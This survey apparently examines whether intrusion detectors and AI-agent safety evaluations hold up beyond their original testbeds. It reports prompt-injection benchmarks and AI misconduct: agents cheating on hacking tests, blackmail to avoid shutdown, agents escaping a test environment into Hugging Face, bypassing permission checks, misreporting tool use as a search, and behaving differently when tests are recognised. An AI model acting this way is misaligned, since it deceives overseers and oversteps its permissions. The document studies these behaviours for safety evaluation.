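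Commercial detectors and open-source detectors retrained on some of the new material did better, though neither matched human forensic analysts. The open-source methods could therefore still work better when given suitable data. This collection has an advantage over most second testbeds because its fakes were already circulating, not made by researchers for the test. It is less useful for estimating how a detector would do on everyday posts, since people tend to submit files they already find suspicious.

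### From AgentDojo to AgentDyn

AgentDyn is the most informative second testbed for AI agents so far. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo's tasks make some defences look more practical than they are. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill can work out at the start that it must read a file and then send money, so a defence can fix that plan in advance and block everything else. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way.

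AgentDyn's 60 user tasks cover shopping, managing software projects on GitHub, and everyday errands. They take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first, so a defence that treats every instruction in outside material as an attack will fail these tasks. Pairing the tasks with 28 attacker goals gives 560 security cases.

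Li, Wen and colleagues tested ten defences with their official code or trained models. They made one adjustment, an instruction to finish tasks without asking the user for confirmation, because agents kept stopping to ask. These are the results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which comes with its own model:

| Defence | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
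| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 (filter) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

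The defences with the lowest attack success mostly stopped the agent from working. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything, so it completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. The tool filter removed tools that seemed irrelevant at first but were needed later. Progent had trouble setting accurate permissions for so many tools, and its mistakes built up over long tasks. Protect AI and PIGuard could not tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. Judged only by attack success, these defences would appear to have transferred very well.

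Meta SecAlign's utility under attack fell from about 80% on AgentDojo to 53.4% on AgentDyn, while attack success rose from 1.9% to 9.0%. Here too the larger loss was in utility, but harder tasks, rather than excessive blocking, could account for much of it. Utility was almost the same without attacks, and the ordinary Llama model that Meta SecAlign was built from completed only 10% of the AgentDyn tasks.

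AgentDyn's mix of tasks is as artificial as AgentDojo's. About 6% of AgentDojo's tasks need a change of plan, compared with all of AgentDyn's, and the share among most people's requests is presumably somewhere in between. CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn is good evidence that it can't handle tasks that need a change of plan, but it could still be useful to a company that only wants routine bills paid.

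### Results that carried over

A defence can still work after such a move. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used language models to design a protective layer around an agent, made up of written policies and ordinary code. One model proposed a design and revised it after tests on AgentDojo revealed its failures. The team then ran the finished design, unchanged, on AgentDyn. The figures are averages over three recent models.

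| Defence | Utility, AgentDojo | Utility, AgentDyn | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 73.3% | 27.4% | 12.8% |
| CaMeL | 41.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 75.3% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| DRIFT | 74.6% | 38.9% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| EvoSafeHarness | 82.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The older defences lost utility here, as they had with GPT-4o, so the move was still hard. EvoSafeHarness did slightly better than no defence, but the 1.7-point difference is only one task in 60.

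Its design process included a safeguard against fitting the testbed. A separate reviewing model, which never saw the test tasks, read each proposed design and rejected rules that an attacker could evade by renaming a file or rewording a sentence. Li, Ma and colleagues tested this safeguard on a third benchmark by repeating the search without the reviewer. Scores on the tasks used for the search stayed the same or rose, but scores on withheld tasks fell by 9 to 31 points in the three settings. One design made without the reviewer protected personal data only when the agent used either of two named tools, so an equivalent tool with another name would have bypassed the protection. The experiment used one search per setting, so the sizes of the drops are rough, but it shows how a defence can unintentionally pick up a testbed's peculiarities.

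The zero attack success on AgentDyn is less impressive than the utility result. The search on AgentDojo used the standard attack template, which is also AgentDyn's default, so AgentDyn introduced new tools and tasks but probably not a new style of attack. One of the three models, GLM-5.2, hardly needed a defence, since attacks succeeded against it 0% of the time on AgentDojo and 1.7% on AgentDyn.

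Attack rates can also agree across sets of tasks. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, planted malicious steps in agents' plans, first on 50 tasks written for the study, then on an enlarged set of 200, and then on tasks taken from AgentDojo. These are the success rates when nothing stopped an agent that noticed the attack:

| Model | Wang's 50 tasks | Wang's 200 tasks | AgentDojo tasks |
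|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.7% | 43.7% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.7% | 48.1% | 50.7% |
| Grok-4 | 26.4% | 83.0% | 76.8% |

Wang compares the 50 tasks with AgentDojo and reports that the attacks generalise. The claim holds for Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.5's results differ by 12 points, and Grok-4 goes from the most resistant of the three models to the most vulnerable. Results on the 200 tasks are within about six points of those on AgentDojo for every model, so the 50-task set seems to be the outlier.

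The results no longer agreed after Wang added a defence that stops the agent whenever its own safety check raises a warning. Attacks on Grok-4 then succeeded 0.6% of the time on the 200 tasks and 47.3% of the time on AgentDojo's. Wang found that Grok-4 often phrased its verdicts in a form the program could not read. The same problem occurred with a related model, Grok-4.3, on the 200 tasks, where attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time, but never on the 50. Testing this defence only on the 50 tasks would have made it look nearly perfect for all the models.

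### What two testbeds have in common

If a system also does well on a second testbed, it can't merely have learned something peculiar to the first, but it may still be relying on features the two testbeds share.

SWaT and WADI are in the same laboratory, which may stage attacks on both in similar ways. They are also physically connected, so treated water from SWaT can flow into WADI. The two CIC datasets share the software that turns packets into records. Campos was surprised that a detector recognised cross-site scripting, an attack hidden in the text sent to a website, from records that do not contain the text. The detector had probably learned an accidental feature of how the attack was staged. If the 2017 and 2018 CIC datasets share such a feature, the detector will transfer between them and still fail on a real network.

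Agent testbeds share models and attack templates. Li, Wen and colleagues focused on older models because they think many newer ones were probably trained on AgentDojo's standard template. They acknowledge that their attacks are fairly weak against the latest models and say their main interest was utility. A new suite that reuses the template can show whether a defence works on new tasks, but a low attack success rate on it is weak evidence that the defence would stop new attacks.

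Shared authors are a milder concern. Several of AgentDyn's creators also designed PIGuard and DRIFT, and one of them worked on EvoSafeHarness. They were not lenient towards their own work, since PIGuard did badly on AgentDyn. But people who know which weaknesses a testbed exposes can design a defence with those weaknesses in mind, even if they never tune it on that testbed. A test by an unconnected group, on tasks the designers have not seen, would be more convincing.

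A bad result also needs careful interpretation, because the second testbed may be harder, as the rebuilt image tests were, or may contain errors of its own. Researchers can identify the cause only if they change one thing at a time, for instance by running the old attacks on new tasks and then new attacks on the old tasks.

### More testbeds and comparability

If every group chooses its own second testbed, scores will be even harder to compare across papers. Agent security already has this problem because most of its benchmarks appear in only one paper each.

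A common format is one remedy, because it lets later researchers rerun old systems on new data. Rerunning a system requires the original program, however, and the IPAL team found no published code for 75% of the 53 industrial detectors they surveyed. A common format can also discard information that a test needs. Several network datasets exist in a standardised version that gives them all the same features, which should make them easier to compare. Campos could not use this version because it merges the records into one file without marking when each recording began and ended. Without those marks, the records of one attack could not be kept together, as the strict test requires.

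AgentDyn avoids much of this trouble by copying AgentDojo's structure, so researchers can run the same defences on both suites. Adding it takes computing time but doesn't affect comparisons on AgentDojo, provided that papers report the two sets of scores separately. Averaging them would hide the most useful information. For example, Progent's utility on the three recent models averages 42.5% over the two suites, which doesn't describe its behaviour on either one.

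## Evidence from running plants and deployed agents

Connecting a detector to a running plant, or studying what AI agents do for real users, gets researchers closer to real use than adding a second testbed does. Few researchers have published such work, so much of what we know about deployment still comes from recordings and simulations.

### Detectors on the running SWaT plant

Researchers at iTrust, the laboratory that owns SWaT, have run their own detectors on the plant while it was operating. *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems* (Raman, Ahmed and Mathur, 2021) reports the results for AICrit, a detector that combines the plant's design drawings with patterns learned from the 2015 recording.

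AICrit raised false alarms during an event at the plant in 2020. One cause was a tank whose level ranged from 250 to 1,000 millimetres, although it had stayed between 800 and 1,000 in the recording. Another was a motorised valve that had slowed with age, from 7 to 9 seconds to open or close in 2015 to between 12 and 15 in 2020, so the flow of water no longer changed when AICrit predicted it would.

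*Challenges in Machine Learning based approaches for Real-Time Anomaly Detection*, a related position paper by Ahmed, Raman and Mathur, reports other problems in live use. Their model of a pH sensor followed the readings closely in training but failed in the running plant, because the incoming water had a different pH. The server that distributed the plant's data was sometimes heavily loaded, so readings arrived at varying intervals instead of the steady intervals used in training. They also warn that the 2015 recording doesn't show how several backup devices behave, so a detector could mistake the devices' normal operation for an attack.

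The live trials had successes too. When the team attacked the running plant, the fastest of their methods raised an alarm within nine seconds.

Raman and colleagues recommend retraining detectors regularly, and automatically whenever new data differ noticeably from the old. To deal with noise and brief glitches, they made their detectors wait until a discrepancy had lasted a set time before raising an alarm. But waiting delays the response to a real attack, and an attacker who changes the plant slowly enough might get the changes into the retraining data.

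These trials are good evidence of why detectors fail after training, but not of how often they do. Neither paper gives a false-alarm rate for live operation, the researchers tested their own detectors, and SWaT is itself a small laboratory plant.

On recorded data, Raman and colleagues found that 35% to 64% of alerts from four standard methods that learn normal behaviour were false. The worst was principal component analysis, which had done best among the simple methods in Sarfraz and colleagues' tests on SWaT. Its F1 of 0.833 in those tests implies that at most 29% of the samples it flagged were flagged wrongly. The two studies may have counted alarms differently, and Sarfraz and colleagues had tuned the alarm threshold on the test data.

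Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a detector for a city-scale plant should catch at least 99% of attacks and raise less than one false alarm in six months. SWaT's attack recording lasts four days, which is far too short to test the false-alarm target. A detector that raised no false alarms in that time could still average as many as 137 in six months (the 95% upper limit, if false alarms occur independently and at a constant rate). The four simple rules that did well on SWaT raised 23 false alarms on the recording, a rate of about 1,000 in six months.

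### Deployment problems that recordings can reveal

A recording can still show how much data and adjustment a detector would need at a new plant. In *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024) used the Morris gas data to train two detectors that learn from examples of attacks, giving them fewer and fewer examples. A random forest caught 98.7% of the attack packets in the test when trained with all 48,049 malicious packets in the training data, but only about 44% when trained with 5,000. Precision hardly changed, as in Kus and colleagues' experiments.

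A few attacks were much easier to learn. The random forest needed only three examples of an attack that used a function code absent from normal traffic. But for most attacks, recall rose steadily with more examples, which again suggests that the detectors were memorising particular cases.

Detectors trained only on normal data still have settings that someone must choose, such as how far a reading may stray before it sets off an alarm. Researchers can tune these settings on the attacks in a dataset, but an operator has no attacks to tune them on.

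Wolsing and colleagues therefore ran four of these detectors on SWaT, WADI and BATADAL, another water dataset, with up to 10,000 random combinations of settings each. On SWaT, a simple check on each sensor's normal range had a median F1 of 0.80 and a maximum of 0.82, so almost any reasonable setting worked well. TABOR, a much more complex detector, had a maximum of 0.79 but a median of only 0.15. On average, settings that had worked well on one dataset did no better on another than settings chosen at random.

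An engineer who understood TABOR would presumably tune it better than at random, so 0.15 does not predict how it would perform in a plant. But if two detectors have similar published scores and one needs much less tuning, the published scores favour the one that needs more tuning.

In May 2026, Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reported that a detector based on a language model produced near-constant alerts on SWaT. The underlying study, *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (Lenz, Raab and colleagues, 2026), used recorded SWaT data, not the running plant. Monitoring the whole process needed more than the 96 gigabytes of graphics memory available, so the researchers gave the detector one stage at a time. The alerts were near-constant in every stage except the fifth, where the readings vary little.

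This experiment is weak evidence against using language models as detectors in general. Lenz and colleagues describe it in a short paper about obstacles and give no alarm rates. Some of the alarms may also have come from the drift between SWaT's training and test recordings.

*Security Implications of 5G Communication in Industrial Systems* (2026) uses a simulated plant to study wireless networks. On one link, a poor wireless channel barely changed the average time between messages but increased the standard deviation from 0.37 to 1.47 milliseconds. The paper reports that detectors that rely on regular communication can raise constant false alarms under such conditions, even when nobody is attacking the plant. A recording from a wired plant would not show this problem.

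### Tests that a model can recognise

A water plant runs the same way whether or not anyone is testing its detectors, but a language model may recognise a test from details such as invented names or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) explain in *EvalDetectBench* that this can distort a score in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

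The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions a possible test in its written reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) counts even hedged remarks, such as "this might be a test", and gives more confident ones higher grades. Such counts are a lower bound on awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Reported rates of reasoning about being evaluated vary widely among 2025 models. Li and colleagues cite a finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in up to a third of runs that tested for scheming. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose from 20% to 80% during training.

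Anthropic's system cards, which report its tests of each new model, mostly compare 2026 models with earlier ones. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than its predecessors. It described test awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and not always verbalised. By September, verbalised test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.1 was in line with earlier models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). That result is an average score over about 4,100 simulated sessions, so it doesn't measure the share of tests the model recognised.

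Li and colleagues measured whether models can tell tests from real use when asked. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, including whether the conversation seemed to come from a benchmark or from ordinary deployment. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and in each of three companies' model families the newest model did best.

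Chats make up 76% of the collection's test transcripts but only 56% of its real ones, and the rest are agents' tasks. A model could therefore score about 0.60 by labelling every chat a test and every agent's task real. All the reported scores are well above that, so this imbalance can't fully explain them, but it may have raised them.

Li and colleagues found a second artefact. How genuine a transcript of real use looked depended partly on which model had written the replies, which accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Every judging model rated conversations with Claude models as the most genuine. In a pool of mixed transcripts, this effect could change which model appeared to be the most aware.

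Asking models directly whether they are being tested probably overstates how often they recognise tests unprompted, and Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound. The upper bound assumes that the models answered honestly, which the experiment didn't check.

Researchers can also look for test awareness in a model's internal activity. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a second system that translates this activity into English. In one test, a simulated user relied on the model for emotional support over many months. The conversation never mentioned graders, yet the translation described the conversation as "a reward-model scoring example". The model still gave the user good advice. In other cases, the translations suggested that the model had recognised a fake environment and taken an unauthorised action anyway.

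These examples mostly came from an early version of the model and from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged, so they can't show how common unspoken awareness is. The translations may also be wrong. Still, the examples suggest that counting a model's own remarks can miss a good deal of its awareness.

### Experiments that change evaluation awareness

Whether a model recognises a test matters for safety only if it behaves differently as a result. To check this, researchers can look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations, suppress it, and repeat the test.

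Longterm Wiki, an online reference, summarises such an experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppression reduced spoken awareness from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The original score of zero was therefore too favourable, although the model still behaved well in at least 91% of cases. Suppressing a pattern may also damage other abilities, which could explain some of the increase in misaligned behaviour.

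According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from developers. Suppression had limited effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Across six versions of the experiment, more awareness generally went with more misaligned behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

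Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of being tested, but this awareness appeared to have only modest effects on its behaviour. OpenAI says such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. The effect seems to be real, but its size depends on the model and the behaviour, so subtracting a standard amount from a safety score would not correct for it.

Training can also change a model's awareness that it is being tested. Longterm Wiki reports that training against scheming reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%, while measured awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Even if awareness had prevented a covert action in all of those 4.5% of cases, it would explain only about a third of the fall, though awareness the model didn't express could explain more.

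### Training towards a published safety test

In 2025, Anthropic published a set of fictional scenarios that tempt an agent to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly, according to Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude why*.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic research report, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on scenarios similar to the original test makes it behave better in general. They generated thousands of new scenarios in which an agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an agent resisting the temptation. The model had finished its initial training on text before Anthropic published the original test, so it couldn't have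 learned about the test from that training.

For comparison, they trained it on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model itself faces no temptation in these conversations and has no tools. The table shows average rates of misaligned behaviour on tests involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

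| Additional training | Amount | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two rows look equally good on the test, but training on scenarios similar to it did not reduce misaligned behaviour in a separate, broader set of automated audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall result in those audits, with about one twenty-eighth as much training data. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training directly on such scenarios is risky, because it removes a warning sign without removing much of the problem.

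Results from released models fit this account. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were trained on the lookalike scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Other changes between the two models may have contributed to the difference.

Both models also recognised the tests. Willison (2025) quotes Haiku 4.5's system card, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results for these scenarios because it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations. There are therefore two reasons to question Haiku 4.5's perfect score. The model had been trained on similar cases, and it could often tell that it was being tested. The training may have made the tests easier to recognise, but the published evidence doesn't settle whether it did.

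The experiments also show that safety training can improve behavior as well as test scores. Adding tools to ordinary safety exercises improved results on the blackmail tests, even though the exercises never required the tools. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment.

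But the broader audits are also simulations that Anthropic designed, so they show transfer to another testbed, not to real use. New scenarios still expose new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Tests built from real conversations

One way around both problems is to build tests from users' requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), OpenAI researchers take a representative sample of past conversations and have a new model write its own replies. Automated graders then check the replies for undesirable behaviour. Because real users wrote the requests, they lack most of the usual clues that a model is being tested.

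The method produces a forecast that researchers can check after release. OpenAI registered predictions for how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 types of undesirable behaviour, and also applied the method to earlier releases. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The worst forecasts were off by a factor of about ten.

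These forecasts were more accurate than those based on deliberately difficult prompts, most clearly where a behaviour's rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across all the behaviours, they had no clear advantage over assuming that the previous model's rate would continue. The method is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a warning. In a study of past releases, the method found a new problem in GPT-5.1, which used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search.

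Detecting rare behaviour requires very large samples. A tester needs about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of something that happens once in 100,000. The graders must also recognise the behaviour when it occurs.

Agents are harder to test this way because their next step depends on files, websites and other tools that may have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI's researchers use another model to simulate the tools' responses, which brings back some of the artificiality the method is meant to avoid. Traces of the old model can also remain. When Li and colleagues had a new model rewrite up to nine messages of real conversations, the results still depended on which model had written the original replies.

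A representative sample also contains few attacks, so it can show how often an agent misbehaves in ordinary use but not how well it would resist a determined hijacker. Red-teaming competitions are a better test of that resistance, though their participants aren't representative of real attackers.

### Missing incidents and unknown denominators

Outsiders can seldom make these comparisons because companies hold the conversations, and publishing them would expose users' private information. OpenAI therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations two to three years older than current use. It was a rough but useful guide to the rates in OpenAI's own data. It worked worst for technical tasks and agents, the uses that have changed most.

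Public incident reports are an even poorer guide to how often things go wrong. Ten reported prompt injections could be the successes from a hundred attempts or from a million, and attacks that nobody noticed don't appear. Reports of attacks on industrial plants have the same problem.

Developers can calculate how often an agent behaves unsafely in real use by monitoring it. Anthropic monitored its own internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1 and found cases where the model worked around safety controls or broken permission checks, or started other agents with such checks disabled. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. In one of the company's tests, by contrast, the model tried to guess login details whenever it reached a login screen without having been given a password.

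The two figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different behaviour and the test created the temptation every time. Converting one into the other would require knowing how often agents meet obstacles like those in the test at work. The 0.01% also counts only the cases that monitoring caught among Anthropic's own staff, whose work may differ greatly from that of the company's customers. Even at that rate, ten million completions could include almost a thousand such cases.

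## Safety decisions that rest on a few agent test suites

AI companies make release decisions using a safety framework, which sets out levels of danger and the precautions each level requires, and a system card for each new model, which reports the tests behind the model's danger rating. Outside evaluators add their own tests, often before release. These decisions mostly rely on tests other than the benchmarks that dominate research papers.

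### The tests behind OpenAI's ratings

Under OpenAI's framework, a model has the highest level of hacking ability, called "Critical", if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. The definition includes no benchmark or score, so people at the company have to judge whether the evidence meets it.

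xAI's framework has named a public benchmark, MASK, which tests whether a model will lie under pressure. A rule based on a public benchmark is easy for outsiders to check. But if release depends on the score, the developer has every reason to train for it. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments with blackmail scenarios showed that such training can improve the score without fixing much else.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups tests of dangerous abilities by the rating they inform. Separate groups cover "High" and "Critical" biological capability, "Critical" cyber capability, and "High" capability for AI self-improvement. Other tests are listed as "additional informational assessments". This grouping helps readers see which results could have changed a rating.

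Public injection benchmarks such as AgentDojo probably played a small part in the assessment of the previous model. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), prompt injection takes up about two pages, compared with 23 on alignment and 28 on whether people can monitor the model through its written reasoning. Many of the alignment tests each cover one behaviour, such as whether an agent obeys warnings or misleads users when its search tool is broken. OpenAI also forecast misbehaviour by simulating internal use of its coding agent. Anthropic similarly drew on simulated sessions and on monitoring of its own staff in its card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

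Some benchmarks have become too easy to inform these decisions. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) notes that Anthropic described another, Cybench, as "saturated" in its card for Claude Opus 4.6, with a pass rate near 100%. A near-perfect score can't show that a model is below a danger threshold, or how far above the threshold it is.

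OpenAI also wrote a new test after a group of its agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a hacking evaluation. The new test measures whether an agent with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Developers tend to work on a failure they have just suffered, so Astra's result is weaker evidence about other kinds of overreach.

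SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test that led OpenAI to change the model in the weeks before its release on November 17. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested versions of the model with different protections switched off. With the separate blocking software off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the test exposed a weak second layer of protection rather than a gap in the full system. The updated version was checked on the same benchmark that had revealed the problem, and requests that neither side had seen would have been a stronger check.

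### Shared evaluators and shared software

A few outside groups appear repeatedly in these documents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research contributed alignment tests to OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, and AISI also tested how well people could monitor the model. The security company Irregular ran three suites of hacking tests on the model and described them in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

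Gray Swan organised the public contest against 13 models. It also ran an earlier contest with AISI, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to provoke 44 harmful behaviours in 22 models (Gray Swan, 2025). The company now publishes a ranking, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and sells pre-release testing to AI laboratories, which it advertises in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*.

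The table shows some of the tests in use and their part in decisions about models.

| Test | Built by | What outsiders can see | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, a simulated network | AISI and partners | Technical report | Supported OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating |
| FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Published results | Outside evidence on GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability |
| Screening-evasion benchmark | SecureBio | Published results | Led OpenAI to update a version before release |
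| Test of staying within scope | OpenAI | Headline rates | Supported OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra is its most aligned model |
| Reward Hacking | Gray Swan | Scores, but not the tasks | Helps companies choose a model |
| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich | Tasks and standard attack | Government research on hijacked agents |

Even independent evaluators may run their tests on the same software. Inspect, a free tool from AISI, runs a model through a test and records the results, and a shared library supplies ready-made tests for it. In early 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* adapted AgentDojo to this tool. The institute fixed bugs, removed poor tasks, and added new tasks on stealing data in bulk and running malicious code through a command line. Most of the fixes and the data-theft tasks then went back into the original AgentDojo, so later users benefited from them too.

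But a shared library spreads its default settings just as easily. The library's version of the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues includes only the standard attack template. The American and British institutes developed stronger attacks together but keep them private. Anyone who runs the library unchanged will therefore get a score for the weaker attack.

Independent checking of the tasks is less common than shared software. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) compared 27 agent benchmarks, 15 of which include safety criteria. By their count, only two of those 15, including their own, had developers who reported that at least two people had checked every task. This weakness matters because Zhu and colleagues' audit found faults in most of the agent benchmarks they examined.

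Koc and colleagues also tested how much a score depends on the harness, the software through which a model reads files and takes actions. They ran 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, mostly in five harnesses, and counted a task as passed only if the agent met every requirement for correctness and safety. Across all the models tested in every harness, the choice of model affected scores far more than the harness did. Among the five best models, however, the median spread was 9.6 points between harnesses and 7.9 between models. A score in a system card may therefore not hold for a customer who runs the same model in a different harness.

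ShellBench also has a shared component, GPT-6.1 Sol, which helped turn users' requests into scenarios, supplied trial runs for judging the tasks' difficulty, and graded 90 of the 100 tasks. It also came third in the ranking. If GPT-6.1 Sol has a blind spot, that could affect the tasks, the grades and its own ranking.

### When agents cheat on the tests

A capability test can also overstate a model's ability, because the model may find the answer without doing the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports such behaviour in all of the institute's capability evaluations. CAISI found solutions that had leaked to the model and attempts to exploit the grading in its own agent tests.

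Kouremetis measured how much cheating can inflate test scores. In the experiment, 22 models attempted 23 hacking tasks under three prompts, and each of the 1,518 resulting records was audited individually. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Without them, the average was 26.1%. Models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from files in the testing system. An instruction that explicitly listed forbidden behaviour cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more after being told not to.

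Earlier audits had found much less cheating. NIST found it in 0.3% of Cybench records, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful ones. These figures aren't directly comparable, because NIST also counted unsuccessful records and the models differed. Kouremetis ran each combination of model, task and prompt once, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any one model.

Cheating of this kind makes a model look more capable, which usually makes its danger rating more cautious. But if an older model cheated its way to a high score, a new model with the same score may seem no more dangerous even though its real ability is much greater. Some of the cheating is also worrying in itself, because breaking into the testing system to find an answer is a form of hacking.

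### One simulated network and a "Critical" rating

AISI's tests of hacking ability include cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into without help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network with a planted 32-step attack route. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The institute then built a harder network, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as having stronger security and no planted route. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The network represents a company that does sensitive research, with separate groups of Windows systems for the office, management and research.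 The model starts on an attacker's computer with no login details and has to recover the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator account.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the medians are a better guide to what an attacker could expect.

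The test leaves little doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve this network. If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 78% (the 95% lower limit). But the test covers only one network, and more runs on it would add almost nothing to an estimate of how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed on other networks.

A single range is also a poor measure of how much a model has improved. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, the average success rate rose from 27% with Sol to 59% with Astra. On Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, it rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, and neither model solved any challenges in the top category. The improvement was clearly large, but its size depends on the test. The difficulty labels may not be fully reliable either,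 since Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

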